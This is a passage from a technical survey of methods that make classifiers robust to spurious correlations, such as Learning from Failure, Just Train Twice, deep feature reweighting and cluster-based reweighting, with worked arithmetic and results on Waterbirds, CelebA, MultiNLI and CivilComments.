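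The gains depend almost entirely on the amplification. Nam and colleagues repeated the experiment at 99% with a first network trained on the standard loss. The second network's unbiased accuracy fell from 74.01% to 49.90% on Colored MNIST, no better than the 50.34% of plain training, and from 41.37% to 25.15% on Corrupted CIFAR-10. An ordinary first network has about the same loss as the second on every sample, so the formula gives every sample a weight close to one half. The learning curves fit this explanation, since the ordinary network classified about half of the conflicting digits correctly, while the GCE network was close to random guessing on them.

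On CelebA, LfF raised unbiased accuracy for hair colour from 70.25% to 84.24%, close to group DRO's 85.43%. On heavy makeup detection, a harder task on the same portraits, it raised unbiased accuracy only from 62.00% to 66.20%.

Nam and colleagues also built Biased Action Recognition (BAR), a dataset of photographs of six actions. The training images show each action in its typical place, such as climbing on a rock wall, and the test images show it elsewhere. LfF raised test accuracy from 51.85% to 62.98%. This gain is a little odd, because LfF relies on having some bias-conflicting training samples to emphasize, and BAR puts every atypical image in the test set. Nam and colleagues attribute the gain to the emphasis on relatively hard training images. If so, the weights can help even where no training sample is strictly bias-conflicting, perhaps because the typical background is less prominent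 in some images than in others.

### Just Train Twice

JTT drops both the special loss and the simultaneous training. It has four steps:

1. Train an *identification model* with ordinary ERM for a small number of epochs, $T$.
2. Collect the *error set*, all training samples that this model misclassifies.
3. Build a new training set that contains each sample of the error set $\lambda$ times and every other sample once.
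4. Train the final model on this set with ordinary ERM.

The limit on $T$ keeps the error set from ending up empty. With $\lambda = 1$ the method reduces to ERM. The values of $T$ and $\lambda$ vary a lot between datasets. Liu and colleagues used $T = 60$ and $\lambda = 100$ on Waterbirds, $T = 1$ and $\lambda = 50$ on CelebA, and $T = 2$ and $\lambda = 6$ on the two text datasets. They chose these values using group labels on the validation set.

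Their main comparison includes CVaR DRO, which minimizes the average loss over the fraction of training samples that currently has the highest loss. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets. The last column shows the share of the gap between ERM and group DRO that JTT closes.

| Dataset | ERM | CVaR DRO | LfF | JTT | Group DRO | Gap closed by JTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
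| Waterbirds | 72.6% (97.3%) | 75.9% (96.0%) | 78.0% (91.2%) | 86.7% (93.3%) | 91.4% (93.5%) | 75% |
| CelebA | 47.2% (95.6%) | 64.4% (82.5%) | 77.2% (85.1%) | 81.1% (88.0%) | 88.9% (92.9%) | 81% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% (82.4%) | 68.0% (82.0%) | 70.2% (80.8%) | 72.6% (78.6%) | 77.7% (81.4%) | 48% |
| CivilComments (16 groups) | 57.4% (92.6%) | 60.5% (92.5%) | 58.8% (92.5%) | 69.3% (91.1%) | 69.9% (88.9%) | 95% |

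JTT closes 75% of the gap on average across the four datasets. Its best result, on CivilComments, is the least informative, because just balancing toxic and non-toxic comments does about as well there as group DRO, as Liu and colleagues note. JTT's advantage on Waterbirds would shrink to about one point against the better-tuned ERM model of Idrissi and colleagues. JTT lowers average accuracy most on CelebA, by 7.6 points.

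On Waterbirds, the method raises the share of waterbirds on land in the final model's training data from 1.2% to 16%. The error set contains 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land (87.5%). These make up 19.1% of the error set, so it has about 257 images in total, and the other 208 come from the other three groups. Each image in the error set appears 100 times per epoch and the remaining 4,538 images appear once, which gives $257 \times 100 + 4{,}538 = 30{,}238$ training examples. Waterbirds on land account for $49 \times 100 + 7 = 4{,}907$ of them.

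For any upweighting factor $\lambda$, the share is

$$\frac{49\lambda + 7}{257\lambda + 4538}$$

A factor of 20 would raise the share of waterbirds on land in training to 10%, but no factor could raise it above 19.1%, the group's share of the error set. At a factor of 100, JTT is already close to this limit. A developer who wants a larger share needs an error set with a higher proportion of waterbirds on land, rather than a larger factor. The factor of 100 also makes each epoch more than six times as long, and the error set fills 85% of it despite being only 5% of the images.

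JTT deliberately keeps its error set fixed, whereas LfF and CVaR DRO keep adjusting how much they emphasize each sample. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues tested a version of JTT that periodically replaces the error set with the final model's current errors. Worst-group accuracy was 88.6% and 86.8% when the set was replaced every 50 and 30 epochs, but 72.1% and 77.1% when it was replaced every 20 and 10 epochs. Accuracy probably drops because the rare images leave the set as soon as the model fits them, and the model then drifts back towards the shortcut. The set that CVaR DRO emphasizes was similarly unstable. Its share of waterbirds on land oscillated between 1% and 10% during training, while the share in JTT's error set stayed at 19%.

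### Finding the samples more reliably

A single briefly trained model is unreliable at detecting bias-conflicting samples. *Learning Debiased Classifier with Biased Committee* (Kim, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) found that, on CelebA, the share of these samples among such a model's errors varied strongly with the learning rate. Even at a fixed learning rate, it differed by up to four points between random starting weights. The paper's method, learning with a biased committee (LWBC), instead uses a group of small classifiers that share one frozen feature extractor. The extractor is trained on the images without class labels, so it has less opportunity to learn the shortcut.

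On CelebA, the committee has 40 members, and each trains on its own random subset of 300 images. Blond men are 0.85% of the training set, so a typical subset has only two or three of them, and most members learn to rely on gender. Small subsets also prevent the memorization problem that Utama and colleagues avoided in the same way. A sample's weight depends on the fraction $c$ of members that classify it correctly:

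$$w = \frac{1}{c + 0.02}$$

A sample's weight is 0.98 if all committee members classify it correctly, 1.9 if half do, 8.3 if one in ten does, and 50 if none do. This weight is graded, unlike JTT's all-or-nothing weight, but it stays small until most of the committee misclassifies the sample.

The committee also changes during training. After a warm-up phase, training alternates between the committee and the main classifier, and each member learns to imitate the main classifier's outputs on images outside its own subset. Once the main classifier has learned a conflicting sample, more members classify it correctly too, so the sample's weight falls and the emphasis shifts to samples that are still difficult.

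Kim and colleagues added these components one at a time on CelebA. An ordinary classifier on the frozen features had a worst-group accuracy of 38.5%. Giving a weight of 50 to the errors of a single model raised it to 64.1%. The committee then raised it to 81.3%, and the imitation step raised it to 85.5%. The committee step also switches to the graded weights, so the experiment doesn't show how much the additional classifiers contribute alone.

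On other datasets, most of the advantage over older methods came from the features. On a version of BAR with 1% conflicting images, LfF reached 48.15%, an ordinary classifier on the frozen features 60.88%, and the full method 62.03%. On NICO, a set of animal photographs that includes unfamiliar settings, the ordinary classifier scored 52.24% and the full method 52.84%.

Another option is to make the single model more biased, as LfF does, but without a special loss. The method of Li, Liu and Hu (2023), in *Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance*, is called BAM. It gives every training sample $i$ its own adjustable vector $b_i$, with one number per class, and adds it to the network's output $f_\theta(x_i)$ before computing the loss:

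$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i) + \lambda b_i,\; y_i\big)$$

All the $b_i$ start at zero and train together with the network. The factor $\lambda$, which is unrelated to JTT's factor, sets how strongly they count. Each gradient step moves the correct label's entry in $b_i$ by an amount proportional to $1-p$, so a sample with $p = 0.05$ moves its entry 19 times as far as one with $p = 0.95$. Over many epochs, the vectors of hard samples grow until they fit those labels on their own. The loss on these samples then drops, so training pushes the network less to learn them. The vectors of easy samples stay small because the network fits those samples quickly.

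Li and colleagues then remove the vectors and collect the network's errors, which now include the samples that only the vectors had fitted. After that, BAM resembles JTT, except that it continues training the same network on the reweighted data instead of starting a new one. They report that continuing works clearly better. Among methods that use group labels only for tuning, BAM had the highest worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, MultiNLI and CivilComments. CNC, a more elaborate method that trains the network to give samples of the same class similar features, did better on CelebA.

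Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delving into Identify-Emphasize Paradigm for Combating Unknown Bias*, measured identification directly. They also proposed their own scoring method, which trains two biased networks at once and sorts each batch by whether the networks are confident in the correct label:

- If both are confident, the sample is probably aligned, and both networks train on it.
- If neither is, the sample may be conflicting, and both networks ignore it.
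- If only one is, it may have memorized a conflicting sample, so it takes a gradient step in the opposite direction to unlearn it.

A sample's conflict score is one minus the probability the networks assign to its correct label, averaged over both networks and all epochs so far. The averaging removes the need to find the right moment to stop training.

To compare scoring methods, Zhao and colleagues ranked the training samples by score and calculated the average precision, which is 100% if every conflicting sample ranks above every aligned one. They used Colored MNIST at an alignment rate of 98% and a version of CelebA with balanced classes and an alignment rate of 99%:

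| Scoring method | Colored MNIST | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 27.0% | 13.3% |
| Early stopping, as in JTT | 45.6% | 47.9% |
| GCE loss, as in LfF | 37.0% | 27.8% |
| GCE loss, averaged over epochs | 89.3% | 52.1% |
| Zhao and colleagues, two networks | 98.8% | 67.6% |

By itself, averaging over epochs more than doubles the GCE model's score on Colored MNIST, which suggests that the model's main weakness is late memorization rather than too little bias. On CelebA, with the threshold that Zhao and colleagues use, even the best method finds only half of the conflicting portraits, and 21% of the portraits it selects are actually aligned.

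Poor identification can also make the debiased model less accurate than plain training would. Zhao and colleagues trained the same second-stage model with several of these scores, choosing thresholds that gave similar precision. On Colored MNIST, plain training reached an unbiased accuracy of 73.6%. The debiased model reached only 49.2% with the ordinary model's scores, which found 0.8% of the conflicting digits. It reached 58.9% with scores from an early-stopped model, which found 2.2%, and 89.5% with their own scores, which found 84.8%. The second stage treats the conflicting samples that a score misses as aligned, so it reduces their weight too.

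### Choosing the weights

Once a method has identified the bias-conflicting samples, it can weight them by how rare they are. Zhao and colleagues found that with this weighting, unbiased accuracy rises steeply in the first epochs and then declines, because the network memorizes the few conflicting samples. Memorized samples produce almost no gradient whatever their weight, so the bias-aligned samples dominate training again.

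Their remedy, *gradient alignment*, recalculates the balance in every batch. It multiplies the loss of the aligned samples by

$$r = \frac{\sum_{\text{conflicting}} (1-p)}{\gamma \sum_{\text{aligned}} (1-p)}$$

where $\gamma$ is a constant between 1 and 2, and $1-p$ is proportional to the size of a sample's gradient on the network's outputs. Take $\gamma = 1$ and a batch of 253 aligned samples and 3 conflicting ones. If $p$ is the same for all, then $r = 3/253 = 0.012$, exactly the weight that rarity alone would give. If the network has memorized the conflicting samples ($p = 0.99$) but not the aligned ones ($p = 0.95$), $r$ falls to 0.0024. The aligned samples can therefore never dominate the gradient, even late in training.

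The benefit of gradient alignment is mainly stability. With the true conflicting samples given, weighting by rarity fell from 90.7% on CelebA at its best epoch to 82.8% at its last, while gradient alignment fell only from 92.3% to 91.8%. With estimated scores in place of the true labels, gradient alignment still had 87.4% at the last epoch. LfF fell from 84.4% at its best epoch to 61.0% at its last, ten points below plain training. A developer without group labels can't identify the best epoch, so the lower number may be closer to LfF's accuracy in practice.

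Gradient alignment also helps when bias-conflicting samples are extremely rare. On Colored MNIST with only 30 such samples, all of them known, gradient alignment reached 53.9%, compared with 22.9% for weighting by rarity and 14.1% for plain training.

Han, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations via Disagreement Probability*, start from an objective instead of a rule of thumb. They want a model that does equally well on aligned and conflicting samples, so they minimize whichever of the two average losses is larger. If the conflicting samples always have the larger loss, this is simply the average loss over the conflicting samples. Since nobody knows which samples those are, the method, called DPR, draws each sample with a probability proportional to the chance that a biased GCE model disagrees with its label:

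$$r(x, y) \propto 1 - p_{\text{bias}}(y \mid x)$$

A sample with $p_{\text{bias}} = 0.05$ is 19 times as likely to enter a batch as one with $p_{\text{bias}} = 0.95$. The share of conflicting samples in a batch depends heavily on how confident the biased model is. In a dataset of 1,000 samples, 5 of them conflicting with $p_{\text{bias}} = 0.05$, the conflicting samples fill 9% of the average batch if the aligned samples are at 0.95, and 83% if the aligned samples are at 0.999. DPR therefore has a temperature setting that adjusts the biased model's confidence.

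The second model in DPR starts from the biased model's weights, because the derivation holds only while the conflicting samples have the larger loss, and a new network has about the same loss on aligned and conflicting samples. On Colored MNIST at an alignment rate of 99.5%, DPR reached an unbiased accuracy of 97.52%, but only 66.47% when the second model started from new weights. JTT also starts its second model from new weights and reached 85.84% on the same data. Perhaps DPR samples too few aligned examples for a new network to learn the digits, whereas a biased network has already learned something from them, but Han and colleagues did not test this.

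DPR's improvement over earlier methods varied across the other datasets. The largest gain was on Biased FFHQ, a set of portraits in which the label is young or old, the shortcut is gender and 0.5% of the training images conflict with it. Accuracy on conflicting test images was 55.93% with ERM, 56.13% with JTT, 70.60% with the best earlier method and 76.80% with DPR. Random changes to colour and orientation contributed to this gain, since DPR scored 57.47% when both they and the GCE loss were removed. On CelebA, DPR's worst-group accuracy of 88.9% was only 0.1 points above two earlier methods, well within the noise. The Colored MNIST figures are not comparable with LfF's original ones, because Han and colleagues used a convolutional network that reached 60.94% with plain training, compared with 35.34% for the simpler network in *Learning from Failure*.

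### Recent variants

The ranking of LfF and JTT can reverse on other data. *Medical Image Debiasing by Learning Adaptive Agreement from a Biased Council* (2024) tested LfF, JTT and a new method that uses several biased classifiers on medical images with an alignment rate of 99%. JTT differed little from ERM, scoring 97.02% on aligned test images and 19.54% on conflicting ones, compared with 99.03% and 4.93% for ERM. LfF scored 77.50% and 64.38%, and the new method 75.11% and 81.20%. At an alignment rate of 95%, LfF did better than the new method on conflicting images (86.43% against 73.64%) and worse on aligned ones (69.56% against 84.70%). None of the methods raised accuracy on conflicting images without losing some on aligned ones.

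Reweighting has advanced slowly since JTT on the four standard benchmarks. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) reports a mean worst-group accuracy of 61.24% for ERM, 77.43% for JTT and 78.63% for the later reweighting method AFR.

*EMO-Debias* (2025) extends this upweighting to recognizing emotions in speech, where one recording can have several labels and a prediction can be partly right. Its version of LfF adds up the weighted losses over all emotions, so it emphasizes the emotions on which the biased model has low confidence, not just whole recordings.

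*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) uses a weight much like the committee's, the inverse of a biased model's confidence plus a small constant. Its biased model reads only the second sentence of each pair, which makes it easy to build and leaves training time almost unchanged. But the developer must already suspect that the label can be predicted from the second sentence alone, so this approach does not cover unknown shortcuts.

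All of these methods need some conflicting samples to upweight. *BiasEdit* (2026) compared debiasing methods on training sets that had none and found that they often did worse than random guessing on conflicting test images. Its own method detects the likely shortcut attributes and edits training images to create the missing combinations, which considerably raised accuracy on the conflicting images.

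## Why upweighting helps, and when it fails

JTT raises worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 14 points, although four fifths of the images it upweights come from outside the worst group. Its error sets on the other benchmarks are even less precise. Liu and colleagues measured recall, the share of the worst group that ends up in the error set, and precision, the share of the error set that belongs to the worst group. The approximate size of the error set follows from the other three columns:

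| Dataset | Worst group's share of training data | Recall | Precision | Error set's share of training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.2% | 87.5% | 19.1% | 5% |
| CelebA | 0.9% | 94.7% | 9.4% | 9% |
| MultiNLI | 1.0% | 67.1% | 2.2% | 30% |
| CivilComments | 0.9% | 96.9% | 7.8% | 11% |

On MultiNLI, the error set contains almost a third of the training data, and about 98% of its examples come from groups other than the worst one. Upweighting the error set still raised worst-group accuracy from 67.9% to 72.6%, so upweighting must do something besides repeating the worst group's examples.

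### What upweighting does to the training data

A group's *enrichment* is its share of the error set divided by its share of the training set. On Waterbirds, the error set has about 257 images and JTT repeats each of them 100 times. Together with the enrichments that Liu and colleagues report, this gives the approximate make-up of the final model's training data:

| Group | Enrichment | Images in error set | Share before upweighting | Share after |
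|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 0.02 | 4 | 73% | 13% |
| Landbirds on water | 6.97 | 68 | 4% | 23% |
| Waterbirds on land | 15.92 | 49 | 1% | 16% |
| Waterbirds on water | 2.40 | 136 | 22% | 48% |

More than half of the error set is waterbirds on water, which the background rule classifies correctly. Liu and colleagues suspect that class imbalance is the cause, since only 23% of the training images show waterbirds. When they removed the waterbirds on water from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%.

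The counts suggest another reason for this drop. In the original data, a waterbird appears in 85% of the images with a water background and 2% of those with a land background. After upweighting, the figures are about 68% and 56%, so the background carries little information about the bird. With the same factor of 100 but without the waterbirds on water in the error set, the figures would be 13% and 56%. Water would then predict a landbird, and the final model could learn the reverse of the original shortcut.

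Upweighting only the true bias-conflicting samples also does worse than JTT. Liu and colleagues tried this with the real group labels and got 75.9% on Waterbirds and 57.2% on CelebA, against JTT's 86.7% and 81.1%. On Waterbirds, a single factor for all conflicting samples can't correct both the background imbalance and the class imbalance. A factor of 19 would balance the two backgrounds within each class almost exactly, but waterbirds would still make up only 23% of the data.

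The choice of images within each group matters much less. Swapping every image in the error set for a random one from the same group lowered worst-group accuracy only to 86%. Swapping the bias-aligned images for random bias-aligned ones clearly lowered it, but this swap also undid the class balancing, because about 97% of the aligned images in the error set are waterbirds, compared with 23% of aligned images overall.

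Class balancing probably explains a good part of JTT's gains on two other datasets, CelebA and CivilComments. Blond people make up about 86% of the CelebA error set but 15% of the training data. On CivilComments, toxic comments are more than eight times as common in the error set as in the training data, whichever identity they mention. Every non-toxic group's share of the error set is less than a tenth of its share of the training data.

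Class imbalance cannot explain why upweighting helps on MultiNLI, because its classes are balanced. The early model classifies most contradictions with a negation word correctly, which keeps them out of the error set (their enrichment is 0.19). Upweighting the error set by JTT's factor of 6 therefore lowers the share of contradictions among pairs with a negation word from 76% to roughly 53%. This weakens the shortcut even though JTT hardly isolates the worst group.

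Perfect group labels don't guarantee success either. Sagawa and colleagues' group DRO paper gave each true group the same total weight and reached 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA. On MultiNLI, the same weighting reached 64.8%, slightly below ERM's 66.4%, apparently because it put too much weight on the rarest group at the expense of the others.

### Fixed and moving error sets

CVaR DRO reselects its high-loss samples at every step. If it selects a fraction $\alpha$ of the training set, each selected sample gets $1/\alpha$ times its usual weight and the rest get zero. The best setting on Waterbirds was $\alpha = 0.2$, which gives a fifth of the images a weight of 5. On CelebA, Liu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to the share of blond men, which gives a weight of 117.

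On CelebA, the selection should have contained all the blond men and nobody else, but it contained only 13% of them, while JTT's larger error set contained almost 95%. On Waterbirds, the selection sometimes included as few as 20% of the waterbirds on land. On MultiNLI, the worst group's share of the selection shrank steadily during training.

JTT avoids this drift because it fixes its error set while the shortcut dominates the predictions. Occasional updates do no harm, though. JTT did at least as well on Waterbirds with a new error set every 50 epochs. The biased committee of Kim and colleagues also updates sample weights during training, but it never reduces them to zero, which may be why its updates help.

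### Mislabelled samples

A sample with a wrong label can look just like a bias-conflicting one. Suppose a two-class dataset has 10,000 samples, of which 1% conflict with the shortcut, and 2% of the labels in each group are wrong. An early model that follows the shortcut perfectly misclassifies the 98 conflicting samples with correct labels. Another 198 aligned samples count as errors because their labels are wrong, even though the model predicts their true class. Mislabeled samples therefore make up two thirds of the error set.

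Upweighting by a factor of 50 gives these 198 samples the weight of 9,900, more than the 9,702 aligned samples with correct labels. The training label is now close to random wherever the core feature and the shortcut agree, so the final model could be worse than the first one on most ordinary inputs.

The balance depends on the noise rate $\nu$ and the share $c$ of conflicting samples. Wrong labels outnumber genuine conflicting samples in such an error set when

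$$\nu(1-c) > (1-\nu)c \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \nu > c$$

Loss alone can't separate mislabeled samples from bias-conflicting ones. On a dataset like Waterbirds, mislabeled samples would outnumber bias-conflicting ones only if more than 5% of labels were wrong, but at an alignment rate of 99.5%, more than 0.5% is enough. The generalized loss in LfF comes from work on noisy labels, where the goal is to downweight hard samples, but LfF then upweights them.

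Chen, Kruengkrai and Yamagishi (2022), in *Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities*, tried to clean JTT's error set before upweighting it. They took each sample's representation $\mathbf{x}$ from the layer before the output and measured its distance from the mean $\mu_y$ of its labelled class, adjusted for the spread $\Sigma_y$ of that class in each direction:

$$M(\mathbf{x}) = \sqrt{(\mathbf{x}-\mu_y)^\top \Sigma_y^{-1}(\mathbf{x}-\mu_y)}$$

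They then removed misclassified samples that were unusually far from the error set. On MultiNLI, this raised worst-group accuracy from 75.5% to 77.3% and left average accuracy at 83.0%. On FEVER, a dataset of claims that a model checks against evidence, worst-group accuracy stayed at about 50%, while average accuracy rose from 86.8% to 87.4%.

From each dataset, Chen and colleagues inspected 100 samples that the filter had flagged as outliers and 100 other samples. They found 24 annotation errors among the FEVER outliers and 1 among the other FEVER samples. On MultiNLI, the counts were 10 and 4. The filter finds some wrong labels, but most of the samples it flags are labeled correctly. It also removed almost no samples from the MultiNLI group that improved, so cleaner labels are at best an indirect explanation for the gain.

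Fazla and Hashemi address a related weakness. A single difficulty score does not separate the effects of the shortcut and the core feature. Early losses mainly follow the shortcut, so any score that increases with the loss does too. In one of their examples, a bird's score changed considerably when they removed the background. An unusual bird on a typical background can therefore look easier than a common bird on an atypical one.

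Their own method computes two scores. It first trains a biased model, and after each epoch it gives more weight to the samples with the lowest loss. It then trains a second model and adds the biased model's log-probabilities to its outputs, so the second model gains little from learning what the shortcut already explains. The biased model's average loss over its training is the score for the shortcut, and the second model's is the score for the core feature.

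Fazla and Hashemi use these scores to keep only a tenth of the training data. They first take samples on which the biased model has a high loss, then fill the rest with aligned samples. On Waterbirds, a tenth is about 480 images, enough for all 240 conflicting images and 240 aligned ones. The table shows worst-group accuracy after ordinary class-balanced training. EL2N is a common difficulty score based on prediction error, and UrbanCars-B is a dataset of car images.

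| Training data | Waterbirds | UrbanCars-B |
|---|---|---|
| All samples | 81.15% | 66.00% |
| Random 10% | 62.15% | 51.07% |
| 10% with the highest EL2N score | 88.13% | 28.53% |
| 10% with the lowest EL2N score | 39.88% | 35.60% |
| 10% chosen with the two scores | 91.91% | 84.27% |

All five rows use class balancing, so it can't explain the differences between them. A single score works well on Waterbirds, where the hardest images are largely the conflicting ones, but it does worse than random selection on UrbanCars-B. The two scores don't solve label noise, because a biased model also has a high loss on mislabelled aligned samples, so the first selection step would select them too.

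### When the weights stop mattering

Even a perfect error set is useless if the weights don't change the final model. Take a correctly classified sample with weight $w$ and a large margin $m$. Under the logistic loss, it contributes approximately

$$w\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m-\ln w)}$$

A weight of 100 therefore has the same effect as lowering the sample's margin by $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$. This is a big change when margins are around 5. But a network that classifies every training sample correctly can keep reducing its loss by scaling up its outputs, and once the margins reach the hundreds, lowering one by 4.6 has little effect.

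For linear models, earlier theory shows that the decision boundary converges to the one with the widest margin. Its position depends only on where the samples lie, so neither weighting samples nor repeating them, as JTT does, moves it.

In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) tested whether the same happens in nonlinear networks. They trained convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights had a large effect early in training, but after 1,000 epochs they had no clear relation to the share of test images classified as dogs. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) gave a formal account of this in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

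The effect can take a long time to fade. In the most heavily weighted BERT models, predictions took more than 100 epochs to settle, while developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four. JTT's final models on the two text datasets trained for at most five epochs, so the upweighting probably still had most of its effect.

In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found that weighted training can fail on the debiasing benchmarks too when the network is larger. They weighted the true groups equally on CelebA and varied the network's width. The narrowest network couldn't fit all its training data and reached a worst-group accuracy of 74.4%. Networks wide enough to fit all the data had a worst-group accuracy below 40%, although their average accuracy was higher.

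Sagawa and colleagues argue that training favours the solution that needs the least memorization. Suppose 50 of 1,000 samples conflict with the shortcut, and the core feature is noisy enough to give the wrong answer on 20% of all samples. A network has to memorize 50 samples if it uses the shortcut and 200 if it uses the core feature. Upweighting doesn't change these numbers, but discarding 900 aligned samples reduces the 200 to about 20 and leaves the 50 unchanged, so training then favours the core feature. They prove a version of this for a linear model in which the shortcut is much less noisy than the core feature.

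Discarding data also worked in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments. On CelebA, they cut every group down to the size of the smallest, which left 3.4% of the training set. A large network trained on this subset reached a worst-group accuracy of 84.9%, with about the same average accuracy as the narrow network. Byrd and Lipton also found that removing samples had a lasting effect where weighting did not. Sagawa and colleagues needed group labels to decide what to discard, whereas Fazla and Hashemi's method makes a similar selection without them.

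The other remedies stop the network from fitting everything:

- **A penalty on large weights.** In the group DRO paper, Sagawa and colleagues raised the usual penalty on Waterbirds by a factor of 10,000. Group DRO improved from 76.9% to 84.6%, while ERM fell from 60.0% to 21.3%.
- **Early stopping.** With a short training run on the same dataset, group DRO reached 86.0% and ERM 6.7%.

Both remedies force the network to make some training errors, and the sample weights then influence which examples it gets wrong. Under ERM, the rare groups have little weight, so most of the errors are in those groups. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, doesn't help because it doesn't limit the size of the outputs.

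JTT also relies on this kind of restriction. In tuning, Liu and colleagues chose the strongest penalty they tried on both Waterbirds and CelebA. Byrd and Lipton find this dependence on the penalty unsatisfactory, because the penalty partly determines how much the sample weights matter and developers have no principled way to set it.

### Retraining only the last layer

A network may not need to relearn its features at all. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained ordinary networks on variants of Waterbirds and tested them on the usual images and on birds against a plain grey background. The table gives worst-group accuracy:

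| Alignment rate in training | Usual test images | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Even the network trained without any birds on the "wrong" background recognized birds almost perfectly in images without a background. It had features for both the bird and the background, but the background features had too much influence on its output.

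Pretraining probably explains part of this result. But Kirichenko and colleagues got similar results without pretraining on stacked pictures like those of Shah and colleagues. At alignment rates of 95% and 99%, a new linear classifier on the network's features recovered the core feature almost as well as a network trained on that feature alone. It failed only when the correlation was perfect and the core feature was much more complex than the shortcut.

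Deep feature reweighting (DFR) builds on this finding by refitting the last layer on group-balanced held-out data. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the fit on ten random balanced subsets and averaged the results. They found that reusing the training data for the refit works clearly worse, perhaps because the network has already memorized the conflicting samples in it.

DFR still needs group labels for the held-out data. Automatic feature reweighting (AFR), which Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, proposed, replaces them with weights based on the network's own predictions:

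1. Train a network with ERM on 80% of the training data until it converges.
2. Record the probability $\hat{p}_i$ that it gives to the correct label of each sample in the other 20%.
3. Refit the last layer on these held-out samples with the weights

$$\mu_i \propto \beta_{y_i}\, e^{-\gamma \hat{p}_i}$$

Here $\beta_{y_i}$ is one divided by the number of held-out samples in the class, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly the weighting favors samples with low $\hat{p}$. At $\gamma = 4.4$, a sample with $\hat{p} = 0.05$ gets about 52 times the weight of one with $\hat{p} = 0.95$ in the same class. On Waterbirds, this gives the four groups 23%, 15%, 31% and 31% of the total weight. Class balancing also helps here, since AFR clearly improved on ERM even at $\gamma = 0$.

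Held-out data removes the need to stop the first model early, as in the method of Utama and colleagues. But the held-out fifth of Waterbirds has fewer than 1,000 images, about 11 of them waterbirds on land. The last layer of the standard network has 2,048 inputs, so it could easily fit all of these images, and the sample weights would again lose their effect. AFR therefore stops the refitting early and penalizes changes to the original last layer.

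| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments (16 groups) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| JTT | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| AFR | 90.4% | 82.0% | 73.4% | 68.7% |
| DFR | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |

AFR does about as well as JTT or better, and it adds 6% to the time of ordinary training (ERM), whereas JTT takes about three times as long. On chest X-rays from two sources, where the source is the shortcut, AFR raised worst-group accuracy from 4.4% to 56.0% but lowered average accuracy from 95.3% to 70.1%.

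Selective last-layer finetuning (SELF), by LaBonte and colleagues, selects some of the held-out samples instead of weighting them all. It selects either those that the network misclassifies or those on which its predictions differ from those of another version, such as an earlier checkpoint. Comparing predictions doesn't require correct labels, so with the second method a developer only has to label the selected samples. LaBonte and colleagues report that SELF nearly matches DFR on the four benchmarks.

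Last-layer retraining leaves the shortcut in the features, and its success on the benchmarks may not carry over to other data. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, studied DFR on medical data and concluded that it can improve accuracy on the worst group but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

AFR scores six points below DFR on CelebA, which shows a general limit of error-based weights. The network does badly on both blond women and blond men, and there are many more blond women, so they receive most of the extra weight. Qiu and colleagues trained a separate neural network to find the best weights from the first model's predictions and the class labels, but it couldn't balance the groups either. With weights based on the true groups, the same last-layer retraining reached 86%. The predictions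 evidently don't contain enough information to tell the two groups apart.

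## Clustering samples into pseudo-attributes

A network's prediction for a sample is just one probability per class. The layer before the output holds much more detail about the sample (512 numbers per image in ResNet-18, a small and common image network). Two groups with the same predicted probabilities can occupy different regions of this layer's feature space, where a clustering algorithm can separate them without group labels.

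A biased network should separate samples this way because its output layer is linear, so it can only use the background of a picture if the features encode it. Waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water should therefore have different features, even though they share a label. Seo and colleagues saw this kind of structure on CelebA when they trained a network to recognize blond hair without gender labels and plotted its features in two dimensions. Portraits with the same hair colour and gender lay close together. They still did after 100 epochs, when an error set would probably be almost empty, so clustering doesn't depend on stopping the first model at the right moment.

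But features also encode pose, lighting, bird species and other things that vary within a class. Clustering splits the samples along their largest differences, and its output doesn't show whether those differences are spurious.

### Clusters as groups for group DRO

*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) addresses the broader problem of *hidden stratification*. A class often contains unlabeled subclasses, such as waterbirds on land, and a classifier's accuracy can vary a lot between them. The paper's main concern is safety-critical areas like medicine. Its method, GEORGE, trains an ordinary network, clusters the features of each class, and then runs group DRO with the cluster labels in place of group labels.

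GEORGE assumes that the subclasses are separable in feature space. If they aren't, its clusters mix them, which is a problem because group DRO identifies the worst cluster by its average loss. If only a fifth of a cluster were waterbirds on land, for example, the other four fifths would largely determine whether that cluster counts as the worst.

In a later comparison on CelebA, Seo and colleagues found that GEORGE raised worst-group accuracy from 41.02% to 65.45%, but with a standard deviation of 15.5 points over three runs.

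### Weighting clusters by loss and size

The method of Seo and colleagues, bias pseudo-attributes (BPA), replaces group DRO with an explicit weight for each cluster:

1. Train a base network with ERM for 100 epochs.
2. Take each training sample's features from this network and run k-means within each class. K-means places $K$ centres, assigns each sample to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its samples, and repeats. BPA uses $K = 8$ throughout.
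3. Train a second network, giving every sample in cluster $k$ the weight

$$\omega_k = \frac{\text{mean loss of cluster } k}{N_k}$$

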